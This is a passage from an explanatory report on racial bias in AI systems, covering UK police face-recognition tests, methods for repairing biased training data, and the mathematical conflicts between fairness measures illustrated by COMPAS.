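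Hooker also gives a practical reason for changing the design. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises it, to repair a dataset, developers must know in advance which attributes are linked to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. They rarely have both. They don't need labels for race, sex or age to find photographs on which compressing a model changes its answer, so this search can point to problems that nobody thought to check for. Someone still has to examine those photographs to find out who is in them.

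Zhao (2026), in *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, questions the idea that models simply preserve the social bias in their data. Philosophers who study data largely reject the view that data have essential features that survive every analysis. Zhao argues that this position is in tension with a common assumption in discussions of algorithmic bias, that social bias survives easily even when people try to remove it.

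The hospital study supports Zhao's doubt. When the model predicted chronic conditions instead of cost from the same records, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled. But proxies for race still sometimes make bias hard to remove. Whether a social bias survives depends on both the data and the analysis, so it has to be checked in each case.

### The face search in the UK's Police National Database

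UK police use face-recognition software from the company Cognitec, and the software's adjustable threshold shows how much a single setting can matter. Police use it to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for faces from sources such as security cameras, phones and social media. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

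The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software and published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory reused a 2022 Metropolitan Police dataset, created to test another algorithm, that contains photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some were custody-style photographs, and others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The gallery contained about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of women and 30,000 of men from each of three groups, Asian, Black and white. No group's results could therefore look worse merely because the gallery held more of its members, as could happen in NIST's tests.

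In 3,513 searches, the gallery included another picture of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of these searches. Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers who were not in the gallery, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: Black women |
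|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| **0.80** | **99.0%** | **0.04%** | **4.0%** | **5.5%** | **9.9%** |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a false candidate in 5.5% of searches for Black volunteers and 0.04% of searches for white ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the ratio of about 140 to 1 is imprecise because there were few false positives among white volunteers. Most of the disparity came from Black women, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%.

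A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the false positives, but the software still missed 13.1% of Black volunteers who were in the gallery, compared with 8.7% of white and 2.1% of Asian volunteers. Those misses can leave a crime unsolved, whereas a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

### Why the gap depends on the threshold

The table seems to support opposite conclusions about loosening the threshold. When it dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the rates for Black and white volunteers grew from about 5 percentage points to 39, but the ratio between those rates fell from about 140 to 4.

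Both changes are to be expected if scores are generally higher for one group than for the other. Suppose the highest score in each false search follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for group A and 1 for group B.

| Threshold | False positives, A | False positives, B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 points | 3 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.1 points | 17 |
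| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.003 points | 110 |

Raising the threshold makes false positives rare in both groups, but they fall proportionally more in group A, so a larger share of those that remain are in group B. The difference between the groups' scores is the same in every row, so the threshold did not create it, but the threshold determines how many people it harms.

In this kind of search, a false positive can make a suspect of someone in the database who resembles the unknown person in the search photograph. The laboratory calculated which groups these people would come from if the faces that police searched for had the same mix of groups as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the false top candidates, compared with 1% of arrests. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%.

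The choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the false top candidates instead of 9%. If police search for more members of one group because they patrol or arrest that group more heavily, its other members will face more false matches.

The laboratory's report does not discuss the photographs used to train the Cognitec algorithm. The test therefore measured the disparity but did not show whether unrepresentative training data caused it.

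### Police raise the threshold and lower it again

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council wrote in its documents that the higher threshold had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

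The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because it combines correct and false matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The loss could be much larger with blurred security camera images, since poor pictures tend to get lower scores even when the match is right. To judge the trade-off, the police would need to know how many of the missing candidates were the right person, and how often the others were investigated.

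Wilding and Boffey wrote that the Home Office and the council would not disclose the current threshold. The Home Office said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. This suggests that the police were using a setting with a substantial racial disparity in false positives, though the Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

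The actual error rates may differ from those in the table. The police database is about 100 times the size of the test gallery, which gives each search more opportunities for a false match, and the photographs are often worse. But a trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every candidate, a safeguard the laboratory did not test. The council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by then because of a false match.

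The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and essentially the same gallery. The new algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Correct matches scored at least 3,981, and no wrong person scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, produced no errors for any group.

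At other thresholds, some differences between groups reappeared. The table compares the two algorithms at settings where their overall false positive rates were similar. (They score faces on different scales, so the thresholds themselves cannot be compared.)

| False positive rate | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
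| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The racial differences for Idemia in this table are not statistically significant. At a very high threshold, however, the algorithm found significantly fewer of the Black and white volunteers than of the Asian ones, and fewer Black women than Black men. The new algorithm still scores groups differently, but it separates correct matches from false ones so well that, on these photographs, these differences cause no errors if the police choose a suitable threshold.

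The comparison shows that the disparity was avoidable with existing technology, but not how Idemia avoided it. The second report does not discuss training data either, and the companies may have used different photographs as well as different designs.

A perfect score in this test does not guarantee a perfect score in practice. Even if each search counts as an independent trial, finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.08%. The real database is also much larger, and in poor photographs the scores of correct and false matches may overlap. The Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the algorithm in early 2026.

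### What the inspectors found

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches, and it published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises them. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the police briefly raised the threshold, but the increase does not mean that more of the possible matches were correct.

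The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some officers had relied on a possible match without making enough other checks. This weakens the argument that human review protects people from the bias, because an officer who trusts the software will pass on its mistakes. Forces had also kept custody photographs in the gallery that they should have deleted, so the people in them were still at risk of a false match.

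Police did not always record their searches, so nobody can work out how often a false match led to an investigation, or whether this happened more often to Black and Asian people. On 4 November the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

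## Repairing the data: methods and results

The table lists six ways to deal with faulty training data, roughly in the order a developer would try them. Documentation and measurement don't change the model, but they help a developer decide which repair is worth making.

| Method | What the developer does | Fault it can cure |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting | Writes down where the data came from, who is in them and what the labels mean | None directly, but can expose any of them |
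| Measuring by group | Compares error rates between racial groups | None directly, but shows where the model fails |
| Collecting | Adds examples of new people | Too few examples of a group |
| Resampling or reweighting | Changes how much each existing example counts | A rule that suits only the larger group |
| Correcting labels | Relabels examples or picks another outcome to predict | Label bias |
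| Generating synthetic examples | Adds artificial examples | Too few examples, if the artificial ones are realistic |

Historical bias does not appear in the last column, because accurate records of an unequal society contain no error to repair.

### Documenting the data

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made the dataset, who is in it, how it was labeled and which uses would be unsuitable. A datasheet for the hospital algorithm's data would have shown that the label was the following year's spending, which might have prompted a buyer to ask whether spending measured need.

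Medical AI often lacks basic demographic information. HMP Global Learning Network reported that researchers who examined 24 dementia devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found limited demographic data for them. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public scan collections, found racial bias in 52% of those it assessed.

A datasheet can record only the problems that its writer knows about. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA describe G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset for hidden problems before anyone trains a model on it. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&Health, July 2026) reported that the study had appeared in npj Digital Medicine.

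G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or camera type, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute helps predict the label. Detectability measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, which a model could learn instead of the signs of disease. ICT&Health gives the example of two skin clinics with very different cancer rates, one of which often put a ruler in its photographs. A model trained on pictures from both could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

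In a public collection of 25,331 skin images, the most likely shortcuts were the year and the dimensions of the image, which can reveal the clinic or camera. To see how much harm a shortcut could do, the researchers planted an artificial mark that was about as informative as these attributes, then reversed its meaning in the test images. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it, fell by about 0.2. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

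Skin colour had a utility of zero in this collection, but a model trained on it could still work better on some skin colours than on others. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and 10% of each group show cancer. Skin colour does not help predict the label, so its utility is zero, yet the model has only 10 examples of cancer on dark skin to learn from. G-AUDIT does not test for this shortage of examples.

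Its rankings can also obscure the role of race when another attribute is correlated with it. In medical notes, clinical specialty often ranked above the patient's race as a likely shortcut, but about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that a model that relied on specialty could still perform differently across racial groups.

### Measuring results by group

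Few published tests of medical AI allow a comparison between demographic groups. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a review of 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both demographic details and results by subgroup, and such reporting has not become more common.

When figures for each group exist, they can show which repair to try. A model may be worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in one group, which better data might fix. Or it may rank patients equally well within each group but give one group higher scores overall, so that a shared threshold flags more of that group's healthy members. Changing the threshold can deal with this without retraining.

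Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, a measure of ranking. But false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital (median difference 12 percentage points) and in 54 at the other (median difference 6 points).

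Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in models whose early training used a racially balanced set of X-rays. Paying for more data to improve such a model might therefore leave most of the disparity in place. They recommend looking at the threshold first, though they did not test whether changing it would remove the gaps.

### Collecting more examples

NIST could only infer that unrepresentative training data caused the racial differences in face recognition. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on face detection, the related task of finding faces in a photograph. The researchers trained the same software several times, each time leaving out one ethnic group. When they left out Black faces, the software got worse at finding them. Leaving out any other group had little effect, even on how well the software found that group's faces.

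The experiment is good evidence that training examples affect how well the software detects Black faces. But the software still found Black faces less often than others, so including them in the training data was not enough to close the gap.

A developer also has to decide whose data to collect. In 2025 Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, introduced AEquity, a method for guiding this decision with a small sample. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct each group's data, then estimates how many examples the group needs from how the network's errors fall as the sample grows. If the combined data are easier to learn than either group's data alone, AEquity recommends collecting equal numbers from each group. If combining the data makes learning harder, it recommends collecting from the group that needs more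 examples.

The researchers tried this on chest X-rays. They used 1,024 images to decide what to collect, then simulated the collection by drawing up to 30,000 images from an existing dataset. The difference in AUC between Black and white patients shrank for all nine diagnoses, by 29% to 96.5%. The table shows four of the diagnoses.

| AUC | White patients, before | Black patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, after |
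|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

For atelectasis, the model improved greatly for Black patients without getting worse for white patients. But the pneumonia gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients, and the consolidation gap narrowed while the model got worse for both groups. A developer who reported only the size of the gap would count all these results as successes.

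Some gaps also remained in a larger and more accurate model. For pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.82 for white patients and 0.74 for Black patients before the change, and 0.81 and 0.74 after it.

### Resampling and reweighting

A developer who cannot collect more data can change how much the existing examples count. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller group or drops some from the larger one. Reweighting multiplies the penalty for errors on the smaller group. Both can keep the larger group from determining the rule the model learns, but neither adds information. In the earlier example with 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, dropping 800 of A's examples would raise the standard error for A from 0.5 to 1.5 and leave B's at 1.5.

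The blood-test example shows that giving groups equal weight can make a test less accurate for one of them. The best cutoffs were 50 for group A and 60 for group B, and data that came 90% from A gave a single cutoff of 51. Counting each of B's examples nine times moves the cutoff to 55, which is closer to B's best cutoff but further from A's.

| | Cutoff of 51 | Cutoff of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| A's excess loss | 1 | 25 |
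| B's excess loss | 81 | 25 |
| Average if 90% of patients are in A | 9 | 25 |
| Average if half of patients are in A | 41 | 25 |

Among ten typical patients, the one from group B gains 56 from the change and the other nine lose 24 each. Weighting the groups equally therefore raises the average loss in a population like the training data, but lowers it at a clinic where half the patients come from group B.

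The groups have to share the loss only because the model has a single cutoff. A better feature could remove the conflict. Suppose half the people in group B, and nobody in group A, take a medicine that raises the substance in their blood by 20 units. The right cutoff is 70 for people who take it and 50 for everyone else, and 60 is the best compromise for group B. If the data recorded the medicine, the model could use the right cutoff for each person without knowing anyone's race. However, someone has to discover that the medicine matters, pay to record it and make sure doctors record it equally well for both groups.

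A separate cutoff for each group would also avoid that drawback, without requiring a new discovery. But it requires knowing everyone's race when the decision is made, and two people with identical blood test results could get different diagnoses because their forms list different groups. It also ignores differences within a group. In this example, a cutoff of 60 is 10 units too high for half of group B and 10 units too low for the other half.

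Developers can sometimes reduce a racial gap by adjusting for a technical feature instead of race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study that reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views.

Experiments that train a separate model for each group have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that this increased errors for both of their groups. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025), a skin-lesion model was still biased after training on equal amounts of data from each skin-tone group, but separate models were fairer and somewhat more accurate. Separate models are more likely to help when each group has enough data and what the model has to learn differs greatly between groups.

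### Balanced data that leave a gap

Two racially balanced datasets can give different results. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) tested AI software that compresses photographs of faces and can lose racial features when the files are very small. Training on the balanced dataset FaceARG reduced racial bias at medium file sizes, compared with training on an unbalanced collection of celebrity photographs. Training on FairFace, also balanced, did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. The researchers suggest that a lack of variety within racial groups may be the cause.

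Racial categories may be too coarse for balancing a face dataset. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) balanced the data using continuous ethnicity labels instead. The resulting dataset had unequal numbers of people in the usual categories, but models trained on it did better than models trained on equal numbers from each category.

A disparity can also return when a model moves to a new site. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of X-rays, skin images and eye scans in which models corrected for bias on one dataset were not consistently fair on others. Suppose a hospital adjusts a model until its false positive rate is the same for Black and white patients. A second hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for a larger share of its Black patients than its white patients, and the model gives portable images higher scores. The model will have a higher false positive rate for Black patients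 there, so the second hospital has to measure the error rates again.

### Correcting labels

To correct label bias, a developer needs either to have experts relabel the examples or to choose a different outcome to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, replaced medical cost with chronic conditions.

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, but developers can check a sample first to see whether it is necessary. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, and the records miss 10% of the ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. The records will list 820 people in A and 880 in B as healthy. If experts re-examine a random 100 of these people from each group, they should find about 2 ill people in A and 9 in B. The developers then know to spend most of the experts' time on group B. The check works only if the experts have independent evidence, such as a new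 blood test.

AEquity compares possible labels using less data. Gulamali and colleagues applied it to 1,024 patients from the data that Obermeyer's team had used. When predicted total cost defined high risk, the estimated numbers of examples needed to learn about high-risk Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When predicted chronic conditions defined it, the difference was not statistically significant. The method therefore identified the better label using about 3% of the data.

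It did so by selecting the label under which Black and white patients looked most alike. Obermeyer and colleagues' separate measures of health confirm that this gave the right answer here. But the groups could also look alike under a label that was wrong for both, so this kind of comparison can help find suspicious labels but can't prove that a label is correct.

### Generating synthetic examples

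Developers can use a generator, a model that produces artificial images or records, to supply examples they cannot collect. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a racially balanced set of artificial faces for training face recognition. With this set, the rate of missed matches in the worst-served racial group was on average 1.10 times the rate in the best-served group across five standard tests, compared with 1.53 times with Vec2Face, another source of artificial faces. However, overall accuracy was lower, and the improvement may not be due to racial balance alone, since the two sets came from different generators.

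Synthetic X-rays have also narrowed disparities. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) reports smaller differences between racial groups, sexes and age groups after the researchers added images of under-represented patients. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), synthetic data reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between demographic subgroups by 15% to 20%. In one dataset, however, the gap was still 52 percentage points, down from 61.

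How a developer uses synthetic examples can matter as much as who is in them. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model that detects COVID-19 in chest scans. The data covered sex and age but not race. The researchers generated 40,000 images, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. The table gives the model's average score across the subgroups and its score on the worst one. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

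| Training data | Average score | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same real images mixed with 40,000 synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Training first on synthetic images and then on real ones helped the worst-served subgroup most. Mixing the synthetic images with only 500 real ones made the model worse, because the synthetic images far outnumbered the real ones.

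Ibrahim and colleagues overstate the saving when they describe the result with 585 real images as a hundredfold gain in efficiency, because the generator had been trained on 62,829 other real images. The generator also had difficulty depicting the patients that the researchers requested. A separate model recognised the requested age group in only about a third of the images, when guessing among the five groups would be right a fifth of the time. A generator trained on few images of people of a particular race could have the same difficulty, and its output would then be a poor substitute for images of real patients.

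Synthetic patients may be more useful for finding disparities than for measuring them. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested a model on synthetic scans, the order of subgroups from best to worst served was the same as in tests on a large set of real scans. For subgroups with plenty of patients, however, a small set of real scans gave more accurate estimates of the model's performance.

### Predicting what a repair will do

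These mixed results support Biderman and colleagues' argument that fairness research still proceeds by trial and error. Researchers measure bias in a finished model, change the data and train again, because they have no theory to predict which change will produce the behaviour they want.

Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. In experiments, giving the training pictures the same share of women was not enough to achieve this, and no current training method reliably does.

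Repairing data is difficult partly because a model can exaggerate patterns in the data. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which classifiers did this mainly when they could recognise a person's group more easily than the thing they had to classify. Language models are trained in several stages, any of which might strengthen or weaken a bias, so a developer who changes the data for one stage can't be sure how much of the effect will survive the others.

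Developers can already predict a large model's average loss from the results of smaller ones. Biderman and colleagues want to predict bias in a similar way, which would require researchers to vary the training data deliberately and track how bias develops during training. Without such knowledge, companies often resort to patches. After Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google spent years trying to fix the fault and eventually stopped the software from recognising primates.

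Some engineers think patches are good enough as long as products keep improving, and some safety researchers argue that people need protection now, before anyone has a better theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary. AEquity also shows that limited prediction is possible, since it used a small sample to choose data that narrowed the gaps in one X-ray model. But it did not predict how far each gap would narrow, or that the model would sometimes become less accurate for white patients.

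### What repair asks of minorities

Most of these methods require a record of each person's race. Such records are often missing, and only two of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used had them. Creating them is risky because a database built to check for discrimination can also be used to discriminate. Laws in some places restrict the use of racial data for this reason.

Collecting more examples from a minority also means asking more of its members than of other people. Gulamali and colleagues warn that targeted collection raises ethical concerns because of a long history of mistrust. They hope that measuring bias openly will help build trust, but did not test this.

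A project at Google shows how an attempt to make a dataset fairer can wrong the people in it. The company wanted its Pixel 4 phone to recognise faces of all skin tones. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that Google's contractors had sought out people with darker skin and offered them $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Former workers said that managers had sent them to homeless people in Atlanta and told them to hide the fact that they were recording faces. Google suspended the project after the report. The scans might have made the phone work better for Black customers, but that improvement would have depended on people who had not properly agreed to take part.

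## What counts as fair: competing measures and their conflicts

A developer who repairs a dataset has to decide which difference between groups to eliminate. One hospital may want a model to have the same false positive rate for Black and white patients, while another may want a given score to mean the same chance of illness in both groups. Each goal is a fairness measure, which defines the quantity that should be equal between groups. These measures often conflict, and satisfying one may make it impossible to satisfy another.

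### The main measures

A system that flags people produces true positives (TP), people it correctly flags, and true negatives (TN), people it correctly does not flag, as well as false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out the common group measures of fairness, most of which use only these four counts.

| Measure | What must be equal in every group | Formula |
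|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (statistical or demographic parity) | Share of the group that the system flags | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | False positive rate and false negative rate | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration | Risk among people with the same score, for every score s | people with score s who have the outcome / people with score s |

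Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring or university admissions but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a system flags everyone with a risk score of 60% or 80%. If most of the flagged people in group A are at 80% and most of those in group B are at 60%, a larger share of flagged people in A will have the predicted outcome, even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

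Another kind of measure compares individuals. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, adapt a definition by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, under which similar people must get similar outcomes. A decision rule f is fair if, for any two people x and y,

d(x, y) ≤ ε implies D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Here, d is how much the two people differ in ways that matter to the decision, D is how much their outcomes differ, and ε and ε′ are small limits. Two borrowers who are almost equally likely to repay should therefore pay almost the same interest rate.

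The definition is of little use until someone chooses d, and people who disagree about what makes two borrowers similar will disagree about d. Friedler and colleagues prove that yes-or-no decisions cannot fully satisfy the definition, because any cutoff will separate some people who are nearly identical. This problem arises when a judge decides whether to release a defendant, but a bank can avoid it when setting interest rates by varying them gradually.

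### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between measures became widely known through COMPAS, the risk-scoring program that ProPublica investigated in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted 5 and above as higher risk. They then searched public records for new arrests within two years.

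| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, responded by citing the figures in the last row, which show predictive parity. A higher-risk rating was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. Other researchers defended COMPAS by arguing that its scores were calibrated.

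Both sides counted the same people but divided by different totals. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They made up 45% of all Black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of Black defendants with a higher-risk rating. The 349 white defendants in the same position made up 23% of white defendants with no new arrest and 41% of those with a higher-risk rating. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has reason to care about the first percentage for their group, while a judge who knows the score but not what the defendant will do has more use for the second.

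The company's defence is only approximately true. Among defendants COMPAS rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again.

Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed considerably when she raised ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics thought was too low, so that only scores above 7 counted as high risk. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and current charge.

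ProPublica mistakenly kept people with less than two years of follow-up in its data if they had a new arrest, but dropped them if they did not. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the figures in Northpointe's defence more than those in ProPublica's accusation, because false positive and false negative rates depend little on how common rearrest is.

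The error rates could affect prison sentences. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of everyone whom COMPAS rates higher risk. Among defendants who would have no new arrest, Black defendants would then serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants. This follows from a formula that Chouldechova derives, which multiplies the added year by the difference in false positive rates. Among those who would have a new arrest, Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months longer on average, because COMPAS rates a larger share of them higher risk.

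### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who have the outcome. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have it. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For any group and any system that flags people,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

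To see why, take a group of N people, pN of whom have the outcome. The system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them, the true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so a PPV of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true positives gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate.

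Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend and the system flags 300 of them. To keep its PPV at 0.6, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 40%. In group B the base rate is 30%. The system flags 180 of the 300 who will reoffend and 120 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of about 17%. The false positive rates differ even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

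A designer can choose which quantity differs, but at least one of them must.

| What the designer keeps equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of 60%, false negative rate of 40% | False positive rate | 40% | 17% |
| PPV of 60%, false positive rate of 17% | False negative rate | 74% | 40% |
| False positive rate of 17%, false negative rate of 40% | PPV | 78% | 60% |

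Putting the Broward County figures into the identity gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants, the same false positive rates ProPublica reported. To lower the Black rate to the white rate while keeping PPV equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 28%. Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ may be better, at least in some cases, for example by using a separate threshold for each group. Even a small difference in PPV makes the error rates much easier to balance.

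*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores read as probabilities. Its fairness conditions are calibration within each group and two kinds of balance: the groups must have equal average scores among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores among people who do not.

If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

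p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is when x = 0 and y = 1, because the rearranged equation would require dividing by zero. In that case, everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so prediction is perfect.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

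### What error-free data would change

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the system has the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features. Cleaner records or a larger sample could not improve on these probabilities, so the fairness measures conflict even when the training data have no errors, as long as base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect.

Better data can still help. If correcting the labels reveals that two groups have the same base rate, the fairness measures no longer have to conflict, although the designer still has to build a system that treats the groups equally. New features can also reduce the conflict by making predictions more accurate. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example above would be 10% and 4% instead of 40% and 17%.

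Faulty labels also distort measures of fairness. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and a system flags 80% of those who do and 20% of those who do not, so its error rates are the same for both groups. If police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 40% of those in group B, regardless of score, the records will list the rest as not having reoffended. An auditor using those records will calculate a false positive rate of 30% for A and 42.5% for B.

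The system in this example treats the groups identically, but the group that police watch less closely appears to be treated worse. Chouldechova names unrecorded reoffending as a key limitation of her analysis, since many offenders are never caught. US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

### Two assumptions about what data show

Nobody can check most datasets against the truth, so choosing a fairness measure usually requires an assumption about how far the data can be trusted. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, using university admissions as an example. A university may want to choose applicants by their potential, but it cannot observe potential, so it relies on test scores and school grades.

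The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that scores and grades closely reflect potential. If so, a university can be fair by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar records. Any difference in admission rates between racial groups then reflects a difference between those groups in the qualities the university is looking for.

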